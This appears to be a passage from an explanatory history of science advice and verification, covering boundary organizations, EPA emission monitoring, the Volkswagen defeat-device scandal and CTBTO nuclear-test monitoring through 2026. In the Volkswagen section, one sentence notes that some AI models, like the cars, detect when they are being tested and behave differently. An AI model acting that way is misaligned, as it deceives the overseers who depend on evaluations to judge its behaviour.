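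This division lets the public see whether an agency allowed a chemical because it was harmless or because a ban would have been expensive. It also gives officials who have already made up their minds less chance to adjust the estimate, and makes it harder for scientists to present their own tolerance for risk as a measurement. William Ruckelshaus, who returned to run the EPA in 1983 after a scandal over toxic waste, adopted the division to help restore trust in the agency.

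But values also enter the assessment. Suppose a chemical gives tumors to 20 percent of rats at a dose 1,000 times what people consume. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, 0.02 percent of people will get a tumor, or 40,000 in a population of 200 million. If it falls with the square of the dose, only 40 people will. An experiment of ordinary size can't show which curve is right, because finding such small risks would take far too many rats. An assessor who picks the first curve to be safe has decided how cautious the government should be.

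The National Research Council committee knew this and wanted agencies to write guidelines for such choices in advance. It did not recommend giving the two tasks to separate organizations, although industry groups had proposed a central science panel outside the agencies. The committee thought the basic problem was incomplete data, which no reorganization would fix. People who cite the report in favor of strict institutional separation are asking for more than it recommended.

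### How people draw the line

In the same year, the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who wanted more public support for science. When Tyndall compared science with religion, he stressed its practical uses and reliance on experiment. When he compared it with engineering, which was also practical, he stressed theory and the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake. Gieryn concluded that scientists describe science differently depending on whom they are competing with.

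This does not mean that scientific findings are just another opinion, as Charles Powers, who helped found the Health Effects Institute, argued at a 1999 workshop on boundary organizations. Guston and colleagues report that he rejected the idea that facts are social constructions, which he thought was not good enough for a farmer, or for a worker about to lose a job because of a seasonal climate forecast. Gieryn's evidence is compatible with this objection, since Tyndall could describe physics selectively and still be right about it.

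Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer (1989) asked how groups with different aims manage to cooperate. They studied the early decades of a zoology museum in Berkeley. Its director wanted evidence about how animals adapt to their environment, amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and trappers wanted money. All of them could work with the same specimens if they filled in the museum's standard forms. Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary objects" for things that several groups can use for their own purposes while still recognizing them as the same thing. The event lists from the Geneva seismologists' trials fit this description, because Soviet and American officials could use the same list without agreeing on which events were bombs.

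Sheila Jasanoff applied these ideas to regulators in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific advisers to the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration. She found that advice worked best when advisers and agency staff negotiated the technical and political sides of a problem together. According to a workshop paper that summarizes her argument (Miller 2006), they often had to do much boundary work afterward to make the two sides look as if they had always been separate.

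Two of her cases show the difference. In 1985 the EPA proposed to ban Alar, a chemical used on apples, and then took its evidence to a panel of outside scientists. The panel found the studies inadequate, and the agency had to back down. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee worked more closely with the EPA's staff. When some important research on carbon monoxide proved unreliable in 1983, the committee and the staff reviewed the remaining studies, and the agency kept its limit.

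If advisers and staff negotiate matters of policy and then present the result as science, a company or an environmental group outside the room cannot tell what compromises they made. The advice may be relevant and credible but still lack legitimacy, and a successful outcome can hide this problem.

### Guston's theory of two principals

The political scientist David Guston agreed that some blurring of science and politics could be productive, but saw that nobody could say how much was too much. He looked for an answer in principal-agent theory, which economists use to study what happens when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) who knows more about it.

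In *Between Politics and Science*, Guston (2000) treats the government as a principal that pays scientists to do research it cannot do itself. Officials may choose the wrong scientists because they cannot judge expertise, a problem called adverse selection. Once the scientists have the money, officials cannot easily tell whether they are doing the promised work, a problem called moral hazard. After the Second World War, politicians largely trusted scientists to police their own honesty and assumed that useful results would follow. This trust weakened from the late 1970s, and governments had to look for ways to monitor research without ruining it.

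A boundary organization can do this monitoring in a way that both scientists and politicians accept. Guston developed the idea in *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science* (1999), a study of the office that handles patents and licenses for the National Institutes of Health. Scientists can use patents to show that they made a discovery first, and politicians can count patents as evidence that research pays off. The office also wrote a model contract for joint research with companies, so its staff no longer had to negotiate each agreement from scratch.

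According to Guston and colleagues, a boundary organization must meet three criteria. It must provide opportunities, and sometimes incentives, for people to create and use shared products such as patents and model contracts. It must involve people from both sides of the boundary, usually with professional staff to mediate between them. It must also be accountable to each side separately.

American agricultural extension offices, which bring university research to farmers, are an example of separate accountability. An elected county committee helps the local agent set priorities and can recommend that the agent be hired or fired. The state's agricultural college employs the agent, so the agent must also satisfy the college's scientists. Agents turn general findings into advice for particular farms and take farmers' questions back to the researchers.

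Guston argued that a boundary organization is stable because it answers to both officials and scientists. If officials push it toward a convenient result, scientists can withdraw the cooperation that makes its work valuable. Officials can stop paying if scientists follow only their own curiosity. The battery dispute of 1953 partly fits this account, since Sinclair Weeks gave way after finding he needed the National Academy's help.

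A weak point of the theory is that it measures success by whether both principals are satisfied. They might be satisfied with a body that produces little of value or whose mistakes suit them both. People who are not principals may also have a lot at stake. Powers said the Health Effects Institute took a long time to learn that it had to involve environmental groups, local communities and the auto workers' union as well as the EPA and the carmakers.

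### The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment

Guston's main example of this stability was the Office of Technology Assessment, the congressional agency that reviewed the evidence on Soviet nuclear tests in 1988. Congress created it in 1972 under a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. Committees requested studies, and the staff assembled advisory panels with members from opposing interests. The reports typically set out several options and their likely consequences without recommending one, so a Democrat and a Republican could use the same report to argue for different policies.

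In its early years the office had to overcome suspicions that it served Senator Edward Kennedy, one of its founders. It later earned a reputation for neutrality, which Guston and colleagues attribute to its accountability to both parties. The staff had to work through partisan differences in each study because they needed support from both halves of the board and from committees with varied interests.

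Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in November 1994 and promised to cut spending, beginning with Congress itself. They ended the office's funding of about $22 million a year, and it closed in September 1995. Several Republicans had tried to save it. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, but it has not funded the office since.

Guston and colleagues describe the closure mainly as a sacrifice to fiscal discipline. That is plausible, and it means the office could have kept its credibility until the end. But the closure still counts against the claim that answering to two principals makes an organization stable. The arrangement protected the office's neutrality but gave neither party a strong reason to keep it open. The practice of offering options may have made this worse, since a party that wins a vote has little reason to be grateful to an agency that also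 supplied its opponents with arguments. Major studies also commonly took more than a year, which was too long for many decisions.

The office was also an imperfect test because both of its principals were politicians. Scientists reviewed its work and served on its panels, but they had no formal power over its budget or board. The Health Effects Institute, with its separate public and private sponsors, is closer to what Guston had in mind, and its recent loss of EPA money will show more about what happens to such a body when one sponsor withdraws support.

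### When raising one quality lowers another

In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues at Harvard compared cases to find out what made scientific information influential: water management in the American Great Plains, forecasts of the El Niño climate cycle in the Pacific and southern Africa, international agricultural research, and North Atlantic fisheries. They also reviewed earlier research and held workshops with scientists and officials. A better-known article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), presented their argument to a wider audience.

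Some researchers who studied expert bodies concluded that information must reach a minimum level of credibility, relevance and legitimacy, and that people may ignore it if it seriously lacks any one of these. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, had little influence because the countries in the biodiversity treaty were not interested in the questions its scientists had chosen.

The water study shows how a local body can supply all three qualities. Farmers on the Great Plains draw on a vast aquifer that refills slowly. In southwest Nebraska, a water district and an extension agent brought farmers, state officials and scientists together to build a computer model of the aquifer. Farmers and officials chose the questions, such as how a cap on pumping would affect the water level. Federal scientists contributed modeling skills and a system of peer review, and the district's technicians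 measured local wells. Several districts in Texas also wanted to regulate pumping in the late 1990s, but they had no close ties to the scientists and lacked the evidence to convince their constituents.

The El Niño study describes a similar contrast between the Pacific and southern Africa. From 1994 a center in the Pacific worked with local managers and used their rainfall and streamflow records. It could forecast how rainfall would differ between two sides of an island. In southern Africa, no comparable organization connected forecasters with users, and forecasts often reached farmers too late or in a form they could not interpret.

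Cash and colleagues also found that trying to improve one quality can damage another, as in the earlier beach example. Keeping officials out of the research protects its credibility, but the research may then fail to address what they need to know. Including more groups can make the process fairer, but it may also change the question so much that the answer no longer helps the people who first needed it.

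The Health Effects Institute had experienced part of this trade-off. A National Academy review in 1993 found that its research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. The institute's distance from its sponsors probably contributed to both the quality and the shortcomings. Partly in response to the review, the institute began to reanalyze existing data, and its later work on the Harvard Six Cities study seems to have improved its relevance and scientific reputation.

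So the trade-off is a risk that good design can reduce. Cash and colleagues themselves describe cases where one change improved several qualities at once, such as using local data in the Pacific forecasts. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy* found something similar when it compared types of policy experiment. The type that most resembled a boundary organization scored 4.3 for legitimacy, against an average of 3.8 for all types. The paper had predicted that this type would have only moderate credibility as a result, but it scored 4.5, against an average of 4.2.

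### Miller's objection and the climate panel

Clark Miller, then at Iowa State University, argued at the 1999 workshop that Guston's theory treated science and politics as two fairly uniform worlds with a recognizable border between them. Miller later traced this view to the United States, where people expect the two to be strictly separate, so an organization between them looks precarious. He thought international bodies had more freedom and sometimes had to create a boundary before anyone could work across it.

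His main example was the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice, set up under the 1992 climate treaty. Despite its name, its members are government representatives, and they have mostly behaved like a legislative subcommittee. They ask others for expert advice, judge its value and negotiate rules. One of their tasks was to standardize how countries count their greenhouse gas emissions. They had to negotiate which emissions belonged in a country's total, because scientists could not settle that by measurement. At one point the rules included methane from cows but not from deer, because governments were responsible for farming and not for wild animals.

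Miller called such mixtures of fact and policy hybrids. In his view, a body that manages them can have considerable power over both scientists and politicians, whereas Guston's theory made it look weak and dependent. Because the advice body needs consensus, even a small country has the power to question a scientific claim. Miller saw a benefit in this, since it can expose hidden assumptions. Countries can also use this power to obstruct, as in December 2018, when the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait prevented the body from formally welcoming a scientific report on global warming of 1.5 °C.

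Miller also classed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the separate organization that wrote that report, as a boundary organization. Scientists write its long reports, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. In 2014 delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from one summary, though the material stayed in the underlying report. An American court would probably be alarmed if politicians edited an advisory committee's findings this way. The panel benefits from the process because governments cannot easily disown a summary they have approved.

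The panel nevertheless tries hard to keep science and politics separate in public. Its slogan is that its reports are relevant to policy without prescribing it, and *The IPCC and the new map of science and politics* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) reviews its long history of boundary work. The wish to look purely scientific is therefore not confined to the United States, although Miller was right that the American model does not describe every institution. The panel also had an early problem with legitimacy, because participants from developing countries objected that its assessments included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

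Climate negotiators and scientists also share boundary objects, such as the targets of limiting warming to 2 °C or 1.5 °C, which Lahn discusses in *Boundary Objects*. A diplomat can treat such a target as a promise, while a modeler can calculate which emissions would be compatible with it. Negotiators and scientists also influence each other through these targets. Governments wrote the 1.5 °C goal into the Paris Agreement in 2015 and invited the panel to study it, so a political compromise helped set the scientists' agenda.

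### Do boundary organizations improve decisions?

Compagnon and Bernstein (2017), in *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making*, objected that scholars of international relations had borrowed the idea of boundary organizations too readily, and that it fits poorly with the settings in which scientists, officials and interest groups actually meet. They also thought that politics was more likely to distort science than science was to take over politics. If they are right, Guston's balance is hard to maintain, because formal accountability to both sides offers limited protection when most of the pressure comes from one of them.

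There is also less evidence that these organizations help than their popularity suggests. Guston and colleagues presented their workshop as a way to find out whether such organizations existed and how they worked, and left formal testing for later. Ten years later, Clark, Tomich and colleagues (2010) noted in *Toward a general theory of boundary work* that most of the evidence still came from single cases in a few countries of Europe and North America. They examined an agricultural research program with ten sites across the tropics and found six kinds of boundary work. Advising one farmer or minister, for instance, required different arrangements from supporting a negotiation among several parties. Their study broadened the evidence, but it covered another successful program, one that had won an award for its science.

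Studying only successes makes it hard to tell what caused them. If researchers visit twenty admired organizations and find that eighteen share control with their users, they still need to know how many failed organizations did the same. Such information is scarce. *Building university-based boundary organisations that facilitate impacts on environmental policy and practice* (2018) observes that organizations of this kind are seldom evaluated and that the results are rarely made public.

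The comparisons by Cash and colleagues are stronger because they include places where information had little effect. But the places they compared also differed in other ways. Texas law gave landowners far more freedom to pump groundwater than Nebraska law did, which may explain much of the difference in regulation. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since farmers and officials who already trust each other can more easily build a model together.

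These studies give good reason to believe that sound science can go unused when it answers the wrong question or when the people affected distrust the process. They give much weaker reason to believe that creating a boundary organization leads to better decisions. A convincing test would select the organizations before their results were known, and compare the decisions they informed with similar ones made without such help. Comparing Congress before and after the Office of Technology Assessment closed in 1995 can't show which later decisions the office would have improved, because the new majority also cut committee staff and changed how the House worked.

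## Measuring emissions at the source, and cheating on the test, 1990 to 2015

After scientific advisers have helped a government set a limit on pollution, officials still have to find out how much each company emits. The company owns the chimney or builds the car, and it often runs the measuring instrument. From the 1990s, the EPA made power plants record their sulfur dioxide emissions for every hour they ran, and companies trusted the figures enough to trade emission allowances based on them. But the EPA approved diesel cars largely based on a short laboratory test, and Volkswagen cheated on that test from its 2009 models until 2015.

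### A market that needed accurate measurements

Sulfur dioxide turns into acid in the atmosphere and falls as acid rain. In 1990 Congress created a cap-and-trade program to reduce sulfur dioxide emissions. The government limits the total emissions from power plants and divides that total into allowances, each of which permits one ton. At the end of the year, a plant must hold at least as many allowances as the tons it emitted. A company that can cut its emissions cheaply may sell its spare allowances to one that can't.

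Emissions trading gives accurate measurement a monetary value. A plant that fails to report 1,000 tons has in effect created 1,000 extra allowances, at the expense of everyone who sells real ones. The EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) explains how the monitoring rules are meant to make a ton measured at one source equal to a ton measured at any other.

Coal-burning plants must have a continuous emission monitoring system. In the usual design, a probe draws gas from the chimney into an analyzer that measures the concentration of sulfur dioxide, and another instrument measures how fast the gas flows. Multiplying the two gives the mass emitted. The instruments take readings at least every 15 minutes, a computer averages them for each hour, and the plant sends the results to the EPA every quarter.

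The plant's staff test the analyzer daily with two gases of known concentration, one of them at or near zero. Each reading must be accurate to within 5 percent of the span, which is a value near the top of the instrument's scale. Every quarter they repeat the test at three concentrations. The gases must be traceable to reference materials from NIST, the former National Bureau of Standards.

Once or twice a year, testers also measure the chimney gas with separate equipment, and the plant's monitor must agree with their readings to within 10 percent. A plant whose monitor agrees to within 7.5 percent needs this audit only once a year, which rewards good maintenance. If the monitor reads consistently low, the plant has to scale its figures up.

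Between audits, the plant's computer compares the gas flow with the electricity generated, which can expose a faulty flow meter. EPA software screens the quarterly reports for errors and flags suspicious plants for inspection. In the most demanding inspections, state officials run an accuracy test themselves, but not every state has the equipment or expertise.

### What a broken monitor costs

Monitors fail, and a plant might be tempted to leave one broken during a week of high emissions. The EPA therefore requires a figure for every operating hour, even when there is no valid reading. The online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR)'s *§ 75.33 Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets the substitute value based on how long the gap lasts and on the monitor's availability, meaning the share of the plant's past operating hours for which it has valid data.

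Suppose a coal plant has no equipment for removing sulfur dioxide. Its monitor normally reads 400 parts per million, which at a steady gas flow amounts to one ton an hour. The monitor then fails for 30 hours. In the last 720 hours of valid data, 90 percent of the readings were no higher than 500, 95 percent no higher than 560, and the highest was 800. The plant's maximum potential concentration, an estimate of the most it could produce, is 2,000.

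| Monitor availability | Value for each missing hour (parts per million) | Tons charged for 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent or more | 500 | 37.5 |
| 90 to just under 95 percent | 560 | 42 |
| 80 to just under 90 percent | 800 | 60 |
| Below 80 percent | 2,000 | 150 |

If the plant actually emitted 30 tons, a badly maintained monitor could force it to surrender 120 extra allowances for little more than a day. The penalty is smaller for short failures. If the monitor has been available at least 95 percent of the time, the rule fills a ten-hour gap with the average of the hours just before and after it, so the plant would need allowances for ten tons.

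This leniency leaves a small loophole, since an operator could switch off the monitor for a few dirty hours and report the average of the cleaner hours around them. But repeated gaps lower the monitor's availability, which makes later gaps more expensive. A plant with equipment for removing sulfur dioxide must also show that the equipment was working during the gap, or report the maximum.

### Results and limits of the acid rain program

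A plant that ends the year without enough allowances automatically pays a penalty and gives up future allowances to cover the shortfall. The 1990 law set the penalty at $2,000 a ton, adjusted for inflation, while allowances usually sold for a few hundred dollars or less. Officials did not have to show that the plant had harmed anyone or negotiate a fine. The EPA also published the hourly data, so competitors and environmental groups could look for irregularities.

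Nearly all plants complied each year. Their sulfur dioxide emissions fell from about 16 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010, although cheap low-sulfur coal and other regulations also contributed.

Continuous monitors are expensive to install and maintain, and the EPA did not require them everywhere. Plants that burned oil or gas could calculate their sulfur dioxide emissions from the amount of fuel they burned and its sulfur content. Some plants with very low emissions could use standard emission rates and records of their operating hours.

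The program's measuring task was also unusually easy, because it covered large power plants that stay in one place and a gas whose chemistry is well understood. The sulfur comes from the fuel, so records of coal purchases provide a rough check on the monitor's readings. The EPA later applied the same rules to nitrogen oxides in 19 eastern states, but mainly at power plants and large industrial boilers. Nobody could afford to fit millions of cars with such monitors and audit each one.

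### A test that a car could recognize

Regulators instead relied on testing sample cars before a model went on sale. In the main US test, the car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets its wheels turn in place. A driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The engine starts cold and warms up during the drive. After a ten-minute stop, the driver repeats the first part of the schedule with the engine still hot. The schedule is based on a drive through Los Angeles around 1970.

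A fixed schedule makes the results comparable, since every car does the same work, but it also makes the test easy to recognize. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's finding that Volkswagen's software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. On the rollers, a car speeds up and slows down for about half an hour with almost no steering, which would be very unusual on a road.

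The software turned the emissions controls fully on when its inputs matched the test, and reduced their effect in normal driving. US law prohibits such software as a "defeat device".

Fully controlling nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, had disadvantages for Volkswagen. Some of its cars stored the gases in a trap that needed regular bursts of extra fuel to clear. Others injected a urea solution into the exhaust, and the solution had to be refilled. When parts began to fail around 2012, Volkswagen engineers suspected that some cars were running in test mode on the road and straining their exhaust systems, according to US charges reported by DieselNet.

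This kind of cheating can occur whenever the subject of a test can detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as some AI models do without being programmed to. Repeating the laboratory test with better instruments would not have exposed the cheating, because the cars really passed it.

The EPA had already sued Volkswagen over defeat devices in 1974, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The company settled for $120,000.

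### Three cars on the road in California

Road tests in Europe had found high nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, hoped that diesels built for the stricter US limits would show European lawmakers that cleaner cars were feasible. It was not trying to catch Volkswagen when it gave a team at West Virginia University $69,387 to test three of the US diesels.

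*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the tests the team ran in the spring of 2013. The cars were a Volkswagen Jetta with a trap, and a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW that both used urea. The researchers attached a portable analyzer and a flow meter to the exhaust, and checked the analyzer's calibration before and after each route. One route followed part of the Los Angeles drive that the laboratory schedule was based on.

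They also took the two Volkswagens to the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, where both cars passed. During the Passat's test, the portable analyzer measured nitrogen oxides about 19 percent lower than the laboratory's equipment. An error of that size could not explain the road results, which appear below as multiples of the legal limit of 0.043 grams per kilometer.

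| Where the car was tested | Jetta | Passat | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.5 | 0.4 | not tested |
| Highway | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Los Angeles streets | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 35 | 16 | 10 |
| San Diego streets | 34 | 16 | not tested |
| San Francisco streets | not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

The Passat also made a round trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers between Los Angeles and Seattle, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. But they stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady highway speed, so the car's emissions controls could work outside the laboratory.

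The researchers found no fault codes in any of the cars and began every route with a warm engine, when the controls should work well. But they had not shown that anyone had cheated. The BMW also far exceeded the limit in the hills, and the researchers suggested ordinary engineering reasons for the Passat's results, such as an undersized catalyst or an attempt to save urea. They also warned against generalizing from three cars. Still, the BMW made Volkswagen's figures harder to excuse, because a heavier car with similar equipment had come close to the limit on most routes.

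### From a discrepancy to an admission

The team presented its data at a conference in March 2014, and the regulators began asking Volkswagen for an explanation. In December the company announced a voluntary recall to correct the problem. CARB tested repaired cars and found their emissions were still too high. The EPA and CARB then told Volkswagen they would not approve its 2016 diesels until it explained the results. On September 3, 2015, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to CARB that they had used a defeat device.

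The EPA announced the violation on September 18. Its page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the cars' emissions in normal driving were up to 40 times the standard. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in penalties over a scheme to sell about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

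The West Virginia researchers could show that the road and laboratory results differed, but Volkswagen did not have to explain itself to them. It admitted cheating 16 months after the team delivered its report, and only after regulators threatened to keep its next models off the market.

### How regulators changed their tests

A week after its announcement, the EPA told carmakers it was adding checks for defeat devices to its own testing, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). It did not tell them what the checks would be. Keeping the emissions limit itself secret would be unfair, because manufacturers need to know what their cars must achieve. The EPA avoided this by keeping the published test as the standard and using unannounced driving conditions to look for software that behaved differently outside that test.

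Carder and colleagues suggested going further, with driving schedules that change periodically and road measurements like those already required for heavy diesel vehicles. Before the scandal, a European Commission working group was already preparing to make road tests part of the approval of new models, according to ICCT (2014), a study of 15 diesel cars on 97 trips. The EU began to require the road tests in 2017.

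### Why the chimney data were harder to fake

Power companies ran their own monitors and carmakers did much of their own testing, so self-measurement alone does not explain why only the car figures proved unreliable. The bigger difference was that a power plant's emissions counted during every hour of operation, while Volkswagen had to control its cars' emissions fully only during the test. A plant that cleaned its exhaust gas only when inspectors came would have recorded its excess emissions for the rest of the year and had to buy allowances for them.

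Chimney monitoring still has a weak point similar to that of the car test. According to the EPA guide, plants normally have to give 21 days' notice of the audits that compare their monitors with separate equipment. A dishonest operator could make the monitor read correctly on the day of the audit and too low afterward. The daily calibrations and the comparison with electricity output make this harder, but the plant's own staff and computers carry out both.

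Cars were easier to test independently than power plants. Anyone can borrow a car and drive it with an analyzer in the back, and the West Virginia team needed no permission from Volkswagen to test a Passat this way in Los Angeles. Nobody can put a probe in a power plant's chimney without the owner's help or a legal right to enter. People who doubt a plant's figures can examine them hour by hour, but the figures come from the owner's instruments.

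## The test-ban monitoring system in operation, 1996 to 2026

Countries own the test-ban treaty monitoring stations they host, so Russia and China run instruments that could help expose their own nuclear tests. They have less opportunity to fake the results than a power company does with its chimney monitors, because seismic waves and drifting gases also reach stations in other countries.

The treaty's signatories created the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in November 1996 to build the network before the treaty took effect. The commission's secretariat opened in Vienna in March 1997 and had 325 staff at the end of 2025. The treaty has still not come into force, so the commission has run a provisional system for almost thirty years.

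### Four ways to detect a test

The International Monitoring System will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when it is complete. By the end of 2025, 293 stations and 14 laboratories had been certified, or 307 of the 337 facilities, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The last column below shows the average availability of data from certified stations in 2024, as given in CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

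| Type of station | Planned | Certified by end of 2025 | Data available in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 88% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84% |
| Hydroacoustic (underwater sound) | 11 | 11 | 85% |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 98% |
| Radionuclide (radioactive particles) | 80 | 73 | 96% |

The seismic stations monitor for underground explosions and follow the design the Geneva group tested. Sound travels so far in the ocean that eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough to monitor the seas. Infrasound stations detect explosions in the atmosphere. Radionuclide stations draw air through filters to catch radioactive particles, and 40 of them will also measure xenon, a gas that can seep to the surface from an underground test. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes release xenon too, so analysts compare its isotopes and use weather models to trace where the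 air came from.

The CTBTO's budget pays for most of the network, but countries must maintain their own auxiliary seismic stations, and some developing countries struggle to do so. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have given money to help them. The CTBTO also needs host governments to cooperate on routine matters such as getting spare parts through customs. Fifty of the 89 hosts have signed agreements that cover this work, and 42 of the agreements are in force.

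### From a signal to the bulletin

At 10:38 Universal Time on June 22, 2020, a small seismic event occurred in northwestern China. Its waves reached stations whose computers add a digital signature to their data, a code calculated from the readings and a secret key. If someone changes the readings afterward, the code no longer matches, but the signature cannot show whether someone interfered with the sensor itself. Satellite, mobile and internet links then carry the data to the International Data Centre in Vienna.

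Software there divides the average size of the waves over a short period by the average over a longer one. A sudden rise in this ratio may mean that a wave has arrived. Many stations have an array of sensors. Adding the sensors' records together strengthens a wave that crosses all of them, while random noise partly cancels out. The gain is at most the square root of the number of sensors (Kitov 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*), so 16 sensors can make a station up to four times as sensitive.

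A second program looks for a place and time that would explain the arrivals at several stations. It works in three stages, each producing a list of possible events. Analysts check the last list, correct the arrival times, remove false events and look for missing ones. Their results go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin. According to Kitov, about 60 percent of the events in the bulletin start from the automatic list, and analysts find the rest in other ways. In 2025 a working group of the member states approved a new program, NET-VISA, which uses machine learning to estimate which events most probably produced the signals. It will give analysts a better starting list, which they will still review.

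An event normally needs signals from at least three primary stations to enter the bulletin. The 10:38 event had 19 P-wave arrivals, and the analysts gave it a magnitude of 3.87 and a depth of zero. Rodgers and Bermudez report in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that the US Geological Survey recorded an event in the same minute with a magnitude of 4.1 and a depth of ten kilometers. Depth is hard to measure for a small, shallow event.

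The data center may also screen out events that appear to be earthquakes or to have other harmless causes. It does not label any of the remaining events as nuclear tests. Member states can get the bulletin and the raw data, and in 2025 about 2,000 people in 153 countries had access. Outside researchers can apply for data under a contract, but only 28 contracts were active at the end of that year.

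The network had recorded much weaker signals from the same part of China eighty minutes before the event at 10:38. The bulletin did not include them, and hardly anyone paid attention to them until 2026.

### Why governments make the judgment

The treaty leaves governments to decide whether an event was a nuclear test, as the Geneva group had planned. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, contrast this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. They must report violations to the agency's head, who passes the reports to its governing board. The agency must also keep the information it collects confidential, so most of its members must rely on its judgment. The CTBTO gives its members no official judgment, but they can examine the evidence themselves.

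The rule suits governments for several reasons. An accusation of testing may lead to sanctions or encourage other countries to test, and few governments would want an international official to make it. Some governments also have their own satellites and seismometers, and the treaty lets them use that evidence to request an inspection, although governments disagreed about this during the negotiations. The secretariat also depends on stations that belong to the countries it might have to accuse. Governments would probably be less willing to supply data if the secretariat could use it to declare them guilty.

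The lack of a neutral verdict most affects countries with few experts. In 2025, 34 signatories had no access to the data. Since 2022 the CTBTO has helped 17 countries open or reopen national data centers, but a foreign ministry without experienced seismologists will probably still follow an ally's interpretation. Without a neutral verdict, each government can also quote whichever finding suits it in a doubtful case.

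If the treaty were in force, a member could ask another to explain a suspicious event and would be entitled to an answer within 48 hours. It could also ask for an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 countries on the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve. Chalmers and Wingo warn that formal requests would make a dispute very public, and that governments might then misuse the procedure.

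### North Korea's tests

North Korea, which has not signed the treaty, announced six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The first, on October 9, 2006, had a magnitude of 4.1, and the data center used 22 detections to locate it within 880 square kilometers. The last, on September 3, 2017, had a magnitude of 6.1, and the center used 189 detections to locate it within 109 square kilometers. The location was more precise because the explosion was much larger and the network had grown. The stations also picked up more than 50 aftershocks, some as late as 2023.

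The search for radioactive gas was less successful. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a station in Yellowknife, Canada, detected xenon consistent with a release from North Korea. The network found none after the 2009 test. About 55 days after the February 2013 test, a station in Takasaki, Japan, measured a mixture of xenon isotopes that matched the date of the explosion. The CTBTO could not firmly link any xenon to the two 2016 tests or the 2017 test. Gas may stay trapped in the rock, decay before it escapes or drift away from the stations, so even a large explosion may leave no direct proof that it was nuclear.

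North Korea's nuclear tests showed that the monitoring system could locate an explosion and report it to governments on time. They were a much less demanding trial of the rule about who judges the data, because North Korea announced each explosion and no government had to use the data to refute a denial.

### Tsunami warnings and other uses

Most member states will rarely have to judge a suspected nuclear test, but many face earthquakes and tsunamis. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, the CTBTO began sending data to tsunami warning centers. In 2025, Cuba and Peru became the 21st and 22nd countries to sign agreements for this service. The radionuclide stations tracked material from the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, and the underwater stations helped search for the Argentine submarine *San Juan*, which sank in 2017. Scientists also use the network to study whales and the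 climate.

It is hard to measure how much support these uses have won for the treaty, but they give a government a reason to keep a station working when nobody has tested a bomb for years. They also give its own scientists experience with the data, which the government would need in a dispute.

### The accusation of February 2026

On October 30, 2025, US President Donald Trump said that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2025), issued the same day, said that the organization's monitoring system "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet".

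On February 6, 2026, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly tested nuclear weapons. CNN reported that he named one test date, June 22, 2020, but gave no further details. He said China had used decoupling, which muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), American reports had raised concerns about China's Lop Nor test site since 2019, but this was the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory.

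Floyd responded the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). He put the system's detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT. He also said that the system had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding.

China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext for its own tests. According to the ministry, Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, said that Floyd's statement fully demonstrated that the charge was groundless. The statement did not demonstrate this, because a network with a threshold of 500 tonnes cannot rule out a smaller explosion or a larger one muffled by a cavity.

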